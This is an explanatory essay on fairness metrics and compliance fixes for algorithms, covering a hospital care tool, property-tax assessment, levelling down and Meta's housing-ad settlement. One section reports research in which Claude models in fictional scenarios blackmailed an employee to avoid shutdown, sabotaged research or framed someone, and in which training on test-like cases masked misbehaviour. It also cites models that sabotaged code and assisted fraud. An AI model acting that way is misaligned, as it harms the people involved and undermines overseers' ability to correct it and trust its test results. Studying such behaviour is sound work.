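Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. This care is meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool scores patients by how much it predicts they will cost in the coming year. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors reviewed the others above the 55th percentile.

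The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. The tool looked fair by the developer's own measure, because black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a tool that accurately predicted cost understated how ill they were.

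The researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, stopping when the next swap would no longer bring in a sicker patient. The black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models the same way, but with different targets. The table shows what share of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were black.

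| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The switch to chronic conditions lowers performance by about a quarter if the models are judged by total costs, but raises it by about two-fifths if they are judged by how well they reach the sickest patients. The second measure is better for a programme meant to manage complex illness. Even a hospital that cares mainly about emergencies would lose little, since the share of avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) hardly changes.

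The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to make the tool predict a mix of health and cost instead, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They used the same patients, inputs and training process, and did not give the model anyone's race.

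Correcting the target does not help every patient, because the programme has limited places and some healthier people lose theirs to sicker ones. The case is strong evidence that a fix can improve overall performance, but only for systems with the wrong target. The correction also required someone to notice that the target was wrong, and the tool would have passed a fairness test based on cost.

### Better information

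A model can also have the right target but too little information. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trace unfair errors to three sources: a model that fits the data badly, a sample that is too small, and inputs that leave out something important. Constraining the model does not supply the missing information. In case studies on predicting income, deaths and review ratings, they found that collecting more data often reduced discrimination without reducing accuracy.

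Property tax is the largest test of this idea. Buyers can walk through a home before they make an offer, but assessors usually know only a few facts about it. A model with little information keeps its errors small by predicting values close to the average, so it overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. The resulting tax is *regressive*, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value.

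Suppose a county with a tax rate of 1% has two homes, worth $100,000 and $500,000.

| Assessor's estimates | Tax as a share of the cheaper home's value | Tax as a share of the dearer home's value | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 and $300,000 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 120% |
| $200,000 and $400,000 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 60% |
| $100,000 and $500,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The county collects $6,000 in every case. As the assessor learns more, the estimates move apart and the largest percentage error, which is on the cheaper home, shrinks the most. This makes the tax fairer, even though no one instructed the model to be fair.

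Smith and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They took the sale price as a home's true value. Their main measure of accuracy was the average percentage error, as in the table. They measured regressivity in three ways:

- **Price-related differential:** the average ratio of estimate to price, divided by the ratio of the average estimate to the average price. It is 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0 in the three rows of the table. Assessors' professional standards set an acceptable range of 0.98 to 1.03, so assessors already have a threshold to meet.
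- **Log coefficient:** how fast the ratio of estimate to price changes as the price rises, on a logarithmic scale. At −0.36, a home with a 1% higher price has a ratio about 0.36% lower. Zero means that the tax is proportional.
- **Suits index:** a comparison of each price group's share of total assessed value with its share of total sale value. A negative score means that the tax is regressive.

In theory, a more accurate model could be less fair. Smith and colleagues derived a formula for the relation, using the log coefficient for fairness and mean squared error for accuracy. If models A and B have the same average estimate, replacing A with B changes the log coefficient by

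[(Var_B − Var_A) + (MSE_A − MSE_B)] ÷ (2 × Var_price),

where Var is the variance of the estimates or prices, MSE is the mean squared error, and all values are in logarithms. Lower error pushes the coefficient up, towards zero. But if the new model's estimates are also less spread out, the first term pushes it down.

For example, let the variance of prices be 0.25. Model A's estimates miss widely in both directions, with a variance of 0.30 and an error of 0.15. Model B's estimates vary less, with a variance of 0.16 and an error of 0.09. B is much more accurate, but switching from A to B changes the coefficient by (−0.14 + 0.06) ÷ 0.5 = −0.16, so the tax becomes more regressive.

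Homeowners' appeals can similarly make assessments more accurate on average but also more regressive. A successful appeal usually corrects an estimate that was too high, and owners of expensive homes appeal more often. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023.

Better models rarely had this effect. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues built two simple linear models for each of 2,059 counties. Both used the timing of each sale and three facts about the home, such as its size and age. The second also used one to twelve more facts. They trained each model on older sales and tested it on the latest year. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly between the two models in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them, or 99.9%. The one exception may have been due to chance.

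A second experiment started from the counties' own assessments. The researchers trained a more complex model to predict sale prices from those assessments and the timing of sales, then added census data about each neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment. They left out states that cap annual increases in assessments. Of 1,619 counties, 238 saw significant changes in both accuracy and fairness, and both improved in 229 of those, or 96%. In the other nine, including Washington, DC, and Queens in New York, one improved while the other worsened. The census data did not include race, but on average the new estimates were lower in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were black.

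The percentages describe only counties where both measures clearly changed, which were about one in seven in the second experiment. For the other counties, the results don't show whether census data would help or do harm.

Cook County, which includes Chicago, has made such a change to a system in use. Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023) reported that in 2018 the effective tax rate on the county's cheapest homes was nearly twice the rate on its most expensive ones. A new assessor, Fritz Kaegi, hired data scientists who used machine learning and better information about location. After the 2022 assessments, preliminary research by Christopher Berry, who co-wrote the property-tax study, found that the estimates had become more accurate and fairer. In *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025), the county assessor's office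 said that Berry's later evaluation, covering 2019 to 2024, had also found substantial progress.

Better modelling may not explain all of the improvement, because officials in the county had previously taken bribes to lower the assessments of expensive properties. According to The Real Deal's *Chicago tax assessor credited with some fixes to unfair system* (2025), the county's assessments of homes now meet industry standards for fairness but are too low overall compared with sale prices. A measure of fairness between homeowners would miss this remaining problem. If the county values other kinds of property more fully, their owners pay part of the homeowners' share.

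### The objection about weak starting points

Critics can accept this evidence and still object that it comes from poor systems. A model that uses three facts about each home is easy to improve, and so is a health tool with the wrong target. Smith and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they ran their second experiment because the simple models in the first might have been far below the Pareto frontier. They warn that conflicts may be more common where assessors already work close to the frontier, and they leave open whether better assessment models would ever reach it.

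For the two measures it covers, their formula suggests what happens when an assessor makes the most accurate estimates that the available information allows. Unless that information is perfect, the estimates will be less spread out than prices, so the tax will be regressive. The assessor could remove the regressivity by stretching the estimates away from the average, but this would add error. The table continues the example in which prices have a variance of 0.25.

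| | Mean squared error | Log coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate estimates, old information | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Old information, stretched until the tax is proportional | 0.14 | 0 |
| Most accurate estimates, new information | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| New information, stretched until the tax is proportional | 0.06 | 0 |

With either set of information, requiring a proportional tax makes the estimates less accurate than they could be. But an assessor who meets the requirement by gathering new information ends up with a fairer tax and a smaller error than before. The error is still 0.01 larger than it would be if the assessor used the new information to make the most accurate estimates possible. Those estimates are the right baseline if the assessor would have gathered the information anyway. If the assessor would never have gathered it without the requirement, the fix should be compared with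 the old system.

Property tax is also a favourable case because its measure of fairness tends to improve as errors fall. An assessor who valued every home perfectly would produce a perfectly proportional tax. The same is true of recall, which would be equal across groups if a programme could identify and help everyone in need. But a hiring model that never made a mistake could still fail an impact ratio threshold of 0.80, as in Menon and Williamson's example, so better information could lower an employer's ratio.

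## The view that a system can pass and serve people worse

Regulators choose a target metric to stand in for a goal they care about. An impact ratio stands in for a fair chance at a job, and the rate of harmful answers to test prompts stands in for safety in everyday use. Some critics of compliance fixes argue that developers can improve the metric without advancing the goal, or even while working against it. Their argument does not depend on how close the system was to the Pareto frontier, because even when a system has plenty of room for improvement, developers can make it pass with changes that help nobody.

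The argument is strongest when the worse way to pass is also the easier one. Suppose a developer could pass either by collecting better data for a year or by taking an afternoon to move a cut-off so that fewer people in the better-off group benefit. Both systems would get the same score, so the requirement gives the developer no reason to collect the data. Before the requirement existed, a good score may well have been a sign of a good system, since hardly anyone was trying to raise it directly. Afterwards, many systems will have good scores because their developers moved the cut-off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, link this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

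### Levelling down

A rule that two groups must have equal results sets no minimum standard for those results. A screening tool that catches 80% of future cancers in both groups has equal recall, and so does one that catches 10% or none. Mittelstadt and colleagues use an imaginary lung-cancer tool, which misses more cases among black patients than among white ones, to show how developers end up with worse performance than necessary.

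To put numbers on their example, suppose that 1,000 patients in each group will develop the disease.

| | Cancers caught, white patients | Cancers caught, black patients | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Lower cut-off for black patients | 800 | 700 | 500 |
| Also a higher cut-off for white patients | 700 | 700 | 600 |

The lower cut-off sends more healthy black patients for scans, which is reasonable given that it finds 100 more cancers. The hospital stops there because going lower would cause too many false alarms. Recall is now 80% for white patients and 70% for black patients, so the tool still fails a test of equal recall. The hospital can make it pass by raising the cut-off for white patients and missing 100 more of their cancers. This helps no black patients, and the total number of missed cancers returns to its original level.

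Few developers would take that last step deliberately, but fairness software can take it automatically. The software typically searches for the most accurate model among those that treat the groups equally. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. The software therefore changes some predictions in each group, just as the fix that lost the least accuracy in the hiring model added people from group B and dropped people from group A.

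A loss for one group is levelling down only if the other group's gain did not require it. The outreach programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied had a fixed number of places, so they could give one person a place only by taking it from another. But a hospital with enough scanners can warn one patient without withholding a warning from another. The employer in the hiring example could also hire as many people as it liked, so dropping 33 people from A helped no one in B.

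Mittelstadt and colleagues checked whether common tools behave this way by running introductory examples from two of the most widely used fairness packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They tested three fairness requirements in Fairlearn and one method in IBM's package. Each time, the gap closed partly because the worse-off group did better and partly because the better-off group did worse. Their only important change to the examples was to allow Fairlearn's models to be more complex so that they could tell the groups apart.

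Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these tests cannot show how much of the loss was avoidable. Standard fairness reports make this hard to find out because they usually give only the difference between two groups' rates. If a hospital's system has 80% recall for one group and 70% for the other, lowering the first to 70% or raising the second to 80% would produce the same reported gap of zero.

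Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and others, which found that most methods for equalising recall lowered it for every group. The methods probably just damaged the models, since their developers had not measured error rates on images kept out of training.

### Reasons to accept levelling down

Some philosophers believe that equality is good in itself, even when nobody benefits from it. On the strictest version, a city that abolished public housing would improve in one respect, because no group would have better access to it than any other. But most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can object to the hospital's last step without giving up their concern about the gap.

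Levelling down can also be a temporary measure meant to extend a benefit to everyone sooner. When Benton County in Oregon faced a lawsuit over marriage licences for same-sex couples, it stopped issuing licences to anyone until the state settled whether its marriage law was valid. Similarly, a developer might hold back a model's performance for a company's most valuable customers until the model worked acceptably for everyone else. Another justification for levelling down is that it can remove an unfair privilege. A college that spends lavishly on men's sports may be unable to afford the same for women, so it has to cut the men's budget to reach a fair level.

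Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can be good, and US courts have sometimes allowed levelling down as a remedy for discrimination. But the reasons depend on a plan for what happens next. When a program raises a cut-off to equalise two numbers, there is no such plan, and its developers may not know that it made one group worse off.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a threshold called the *minimum rate constraint*. A regulator would require, for example, recall of at least 70% in every group rather than equal recall across groups. The hospital would pass after lowering the cut-off for black patients, and would gain nothing by missing more cancers in white patients.

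They compared the two kinds of threshold on a standard dataset in which a model gave positive decisions to men more often than to women. As they tightened a requirement that the rates be equal, the men's rate kept falling. When they raised a minimum rate instead, the women's rate climbed until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. The results come from the data used to fit the models, so the rates could differ somewhat for new people.

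Levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than an ordinary fix that reaches the same degree of equality. In the hiring example, a minimum selection rate of 24% would make the employer hire 60 more people from B and leave A alone. That fix loses 6 units, while the fix with the smallest loss reaches the same ratio by losing about 3.3. However, levelling up would give jobs to 27 more people from B than the other fix, and nobody from A would lose one.

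A minimum rate is still only a stand-in for what people need, since a tool that flagged every patient would have perfect recall but be useless for deciding whom to scan. The regulator also has to pick the minimum, which means deciding openly how many missed cancers are acceptable.

### The settlement over Meta's housing ads

The best-documented real case concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. An advertiser could aim a housing ad at everyone in a city, but Meta's algorithms then chose which of those people saw it by predicting who would find it relevant. According to the department's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the government alleged that these predictions relied partly on users' sex and race, so the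 people who saw an ad differed from those eligible to see it.

Meta settled within a week. It agreed to stop using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a new *Variance Reduction System* for housing ads. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary. Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026.

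The settlement's target metric is called *variance*, although it is not the statistical variance in the property-tax formula. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. An *impression* is one display of an ad to one user. Let *e* be a group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. Let *d* be the group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. Then

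variance = ½ × the sum of |*e* − *d*| over all groups.

Suppose the eligible audience's impressions went 60% to white users, 20% to black users, 15% to Hispanic users and 5% to others, while a housing ad's impressions went 75%, 8%, 12% and 5% to the same groups. The differences are 15, 12, 3 and 0 percentage points, which add up to 30. The variance is half of that, 15%, which is the share of the ad's impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. To reduce the variance to 10%, Meta would have to move 5% of the impressions.

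Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postal areas. The threshold applies to its housing ads as a whole. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, 81% must have a variance by race of 10% or less.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the government approved, checks the results every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met every target from May to August 2024. Guidehouse also reported a pass for the previous four months, with a thinner margin for race. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

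| Limit on variance | Share of ads required to meet it | January to April 2024 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| By sex, 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| By estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

### How the system changes who sees an ad

Each time Meta has a space to fill on a user's screen, it holds an instant auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins, where

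total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta bid for them.

The Variance Reduction System raises or lowers an ad's bid by multiplying it by a number. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 1, an action rate of 0.02 for one user and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.03, so it loses to a rival at 0.035. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the value rises to 0.04 and the ad wins. If the ad has already gone too often to users like this one, the system might halve the bid, which cuts the value to 0.02.

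The system chooses the multiplier by predicting whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the gap. It bases the prediction on a numerical summary of the user and a recent measurement of the ad's variance, which it repeats as the ad runs. It does not use the individual user's race or sex. Advertisers do not see the multiplier or its effect on what they pay.

The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" variance by sex and estimated race, and called the settlement groundbreaking. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quoted Meta as promising a more "equitable distribution of ads". Both statements are about how Meta divides impressions between groups, not how many people will see an ad.

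### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used six other ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. They chose the first two because they expected Meta to show the hair product mostly to black women and golf mostly to white men.

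Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with 7,500 each of black men, black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers which media market an ad's viewers were in but not their race, so the researchers included only black voters from some markets and only white voters from others, and worked out race from location. Six ads, two characteristics and three separate audiences made 36 pairs.

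The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 race tests, it reduced variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. There was little variance by sex to fix, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system.

But across the 36 pairs, the system reduced average reach, the number of different people who saw an ad, by 9.82%. The cost of reaching each person rose by an average of 12.02%. Both copies had the same budget, so these are mostly two measures of the same loss.

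For the hair-product ad, Imana and colleagues also broke down reach by group, with three comparisons by race and three by sex. All three comparisons by sex and one by race are clear cases of levelling down, because both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. In another comparison by race, one group's reach fell substantially without a corresponding gain for the other.

They don't show that the settlement usually harms the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a housing ad reaches 1,000 people without the system, 350 of them black, and 900 people with it, 387 of them black. Total reach falls by a tenth, but 37 more black users see the ad. The published breakdown covers a product ad that already went mostly to black users, whereas the government was worried about housing ads that some groups would not see.

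The experiment has other limits. The ads were small and brief, and the system took a few hours to have an effect, so longer campaigns might give different results. The two copies of each ad went to different audiences so they wouldn't bid against each other, and one audience may have attracted more competition from other advertisers. The measured effect of the Variance Reduction System also includes the effect of any other difference in how Meta treats ads labeled as housing.

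The variance results also depend on an estimate. Outsiders cannot see the eligible audience's past impressions, so the researchers used the average audience of the ads that had the system on. That tends to make those ads look close to the target. Their estimate of the black share, 42%, was still reasonable, because a separate check of how many voters Meta could match to accounts gave 43%. The fall in reach does not depend on this estimate.

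Another test supports binding thresholds. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which had no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, black users received 43–44% of its impressions. With a job or credit label, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% with no label, and variance stayed above 10%. The test used one ad with three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much more weakly where it had no legal target to meet.

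### What the variance metric leaves out

The settlement's metric allows these losses because it compares only shares of impressions. If Meta showed an ad half as often to everyone, the variance would not change. The metric also counts displays instead of people. If men and women each received half of the eligible audience's impressions, an ad that Meta showed once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead, so that repeated displays to the same person would not count.

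Another gap comes from counting ads equally whatever their size. If 81% of ads must comply, Meta may choose which 19% need not. To see how much this could matter, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for about 19%. Under the stricter limit of 5%, 39% of ads need not comply, and choosing the largest ones could exclude 90.3% of impressions from the system.

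This calculation shows what the terms permit, and it assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ones. There is no evidence that Meta exempts its largest advertisers. Regulators could close the gap by setting separate targets for small and large ads, as Imana and colleagues suggest, or by having the reviewer check whether the ads that miss the limit are unusually large. Guidehouse works mainly from totals that Meta supplies for each ad and receives no cost information, so its reports could confirm every target without revealing a fall in reach.

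Imana and colleagues also suggest barring the system from reducing an ad's total impressions. They cite earlier simulations in which fairness rules for advertising risked levelling down without such a limit. Baumann, who led those simulations, also identifies cases in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) where constraints meant to make a system fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

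### A cheaper way to balance an audience

Balancing the audience could itself reduce reach, or the loss could come from Meta's method of balancing it. To find out, Imana and colleagues tried a simple alternative. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, black men and black women, and compared their total reach with that of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They again ran 36 comparisons with the same six ads.

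In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more black users, more white users, more women and more men. It also cost less per person reached. At least in these small campaigns, Meta could have balanced its audiences in a way that was better for users and advertisers than the system it built.

A split campaign might not meet the settlement's targets, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. Housing advertisers could not easily split their campaigns themselves, since the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on race or sex. Meta would have to split the budgets for them, using the same estimates of race that it already uses to measure variance. Imana and colleagues present the method as evidence that better options exist, but do not say which one Meta should adopt.

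### Training on cases like the test

A language model can also pass a safety threshold because its training covers the test and little else. Anthropic found an example while trying to correct a serious fault in its Claude models. In fictional scenarios, models with access to a company's email sometimes blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's research summary *Teaching Claude why*.

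*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), gives the full account. They gave models three kinds of *honeypot*, a test that tempts a model to misbehave. The models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only the responses in which a model resisted temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on them.

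This helped less than they expected, so they produced new responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect human decisions. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses showed the same good behaviour but more often explained the ethical reasons for it. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

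| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Under a policy that allowed misbehaviour in at most 2% of honeypots, the model would have failed before the training on 85 million tokens and passed after it. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a broader range of misbehaviour, and training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results. They call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

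The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released. It and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained by other methods. A blackmail score near zero is also weak evidence about other faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments.

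This evidence supports a narrower claim than the Meta case does. The audit found that training on the test did not improve Claude's behavior, but it did not find that the training made it worse. People would be worse off if they relied on the score, for example by giving the model more freedom to act without supervision. Anthropic also did the research on its own models, and the audit covers a limited set of faults. Other off-target effects of safety training need different tests.

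The fix in the last row of the table did better on both counts. Its dataset consists of conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations look much less like the honeypots, but they reduced misbehaviour about as much as the largest test-like dataset did, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on the audit of the models the researchers compared. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19%.

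The better fix therefore needed less training data, but the researchers had to try many datasets to find it. They could not have known which fix was better from the honeypot scores alone, since both fixes reduced misbehaviour to about 1%.

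## Whether the system had room to improve

People disagree about whether a compliance fix will lower a system's performance much because they disagree about how close the system was to the Pareto frontier before the fix. Studies of property tax and public programmes found plenty of room for improvement, but a regulator or a court usually has to judge how much room one particular system had.

The direct way to find out whether a system had room to improve is to look for a model that is fairer and at least as accurate. US lawyers use the term *less discriminatory alternative* for a practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

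### A test for room to improve

An analyst who tries a hundred models on the same records and keeps the best will choose partly by luck. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test that accounts for this luck. An algorithm is defined as improvable if another permitted algorithm is more accurate for each of two groups and has a smaller gap between them. The analyst decides beforehand how to measure accuracy and fairness and which algorithms to permit, for instance only those that fill a fixed number of places. Under this definition, an algorithm that closes the gap by making one group's results less accurate does not count as an improvement.

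The test has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into two parts. Auerbach and colleagues use halves.
2. Build a candidate model from the first part, by any method.
3. Compare the candidate with the current system on the second part, which played no role in building it. For each of the three conditions, calculate a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing so large an improvement if there were really none. Keep the largest of the three, because the candidate has to meet every condition.
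4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. Conclude that the system is improvable only if the median is below half the usual significance level, so 0.025 instead of 0.05.

Repeating the split makes cheating harder. Someone who wants to prove discrimination could quietly rerun a single split until it gave a p-value below 0.05. If no improvement existed and each attempt were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 40% of the time. With the median of seven splits, at least four p-values would have to fall below 0.025 in the same attempt, which would happen less than once in 70,000 attempts. Real splits reuse the same records, so they are not independent and the protection is weaker. Auerbach and colleagues proved that, with enough splits, the median is still harder to manipulate than a single split.

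They applied the test to the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. The data covered 48,784 patients. A model's accuracy for each group was the average number of active chronic conditions that the patients it enrolled from that group had in the following year. Unfairness was the difference between the two groups' averages. The candidate models predicted chronic conditions instead of cost, did not use race, and enrolled about 3% of patients, as the hospital did. The table shows results averaged over seven splits for one type of candidate, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

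| | Conditions per enrolled black patient | Conditions per enrolled white patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's tool | 6.54 | 5.13 | 1.41 |
| Candidate | 7.60 | 7.35 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, so the hospital's tool was clearly not on the frontier for these measures. The candidate's gap is 82% smaller, but some of that could be due to chance. When Auerbach and colleagues tested for larger and larger reductions, the data supported a reduction of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. The measures are averages over enrolled patients, so they don't reflect how many people from each group get a place.

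### When the search finds nothing

Auerbach and colleagues also ran the test with a different measure of accuracy, the average cost of the enrolled patients, and could not show that the tool was improvable. The tool's developer built it to predict cost, so there may be little room to improve it for that purpose. But the candidate algorithms still predicted chronic conditions, and a search designed around cost might have found a better one.

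A single example of a better version proves that a system had room to improve, however crude the search that found it. Proving that it had no room would require ruling out every alternative, so a search that finds no improvement is only evidence, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

Estimating the frontier itself can strengthen a negative result. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) presents a method for doing this and for estimating how far a given algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier. A regulator can learn more from this distance than from a yes or no answer, since a system can be off the frontier by an amount too small to matter. But according to Auerbach and colleagues, the method does not handle limits such as a fixed number of places, so it would not suit the hospital's programme without further work.

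A developer can also keep searching until there is little left to gain. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a procedure that gives an upper bound on the benefit of further searching. A company could use this bound, in addition to the number of models it tried, to justify its decision to stop.

Outsiders usually have less data and fewer resources than the developer. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) proposes a way for a plaintiff in that position to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The method measures fairness by the difference between the groups' average scores, on the ground that courts and regulators have often looked at selection rates.

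### Outcomes that nobody recorded

All of these tests require data on people's actual outcomes. A lender has that data only for its borrowers, and an employer has it only for the people it hired.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) works out what an analyst can still prove by considering every possible set of missing outcomes. Suppose that 100 past loan applicants had the same profile, and a new model would reject them all. Loan officers lent to 80 of them, and 72 repaid. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, accepting all 100 would be wrong 28 times and rejecting them all would be wrong 72 times, so the model is making a mistake whatever the missing outcomes are. But if the officers had lent to only 30, of whom 27 repaid, the number of good borrowers could be anything from 27 to 97, and an analyst could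 not tell from the records which decision was better.

Liu and colleagues consider systems judged by their share of correct decisions and by the difference in selection rates between two groups. They give a criterion for whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put the current system on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

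An analyst can estimate the whole frontier by also assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who were selected would have turned out no differently from those who were not. This assumption would be false if loan officers relied on something they noticed in an interview and never wrote down. Liu and colleagues were still developing software and real-world applications in October 2026, so nobody yet knows how often their weaker assumptions will lead to a clear answer.

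### A frontier drawn from limited data

Even when they have complete outcome data, developers see only a sample of the people their system will be used on. Fallah and colleagues studied how this limit affects a developer who knows which trade-off it wants and must use one model for two groups, as US lenders generally do.

Suppose a lender's model has two numbers to set. The best settings are (0, 0) for group A and (1, 0) for group B, and each group's extra error is the squared distance from its best setting. A lender that cares equally about both groups would choose the midpoint, (0.5, 0). Because its data are limited, the lender ends up at (0.6, 0.1).

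| Setting | Extra error, group A | Extra error, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimated: (0.6, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The average error hardly changes, but group A now has more than twice as much extra error as group B. Most of the change is a move along the frontier. The setting (0.6, 0) would be on the frontier, with extra errors of 0.36 and 0.16, and the lender's model has only 0.01 more error than that for each group.

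Fallah and colleagues showed that this pattern is general in linear models. A small departure from the intended setting barely changes the weighted average error, because the harm to one group nearly cancels the benefit to the other. The loss in the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, but the shift between groups shrinks only in inverse proportion to its square root, so a hundred times more data would cut the loss to about a hundredth and the shift to about a tenth. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could believe the system has reached the intended point on the frontier while one group bears far more of the errors than planned.

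The remedy depends on which data the developer lacks. If a lender knows the characteristics of all its applicants but has repayment records for only a few, it should collect more records from whichever of the two groups has outcomes that are harder to predict, or errors the lender considers more important. If it also has to learn what its applicants are like, this adds error that grows with the difference between the two groups' best models. When that difference is large, the lender should collect similar numbers of records from each group.

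These results cover worst cases in fairly simple models, although Fallah and colleagues found the same mechanisms in a wider class that includes logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. The results suggest that a system that barely passes a fairness threshold on one sample could easily fail on the next.

### Comparisons of ready-made fixes

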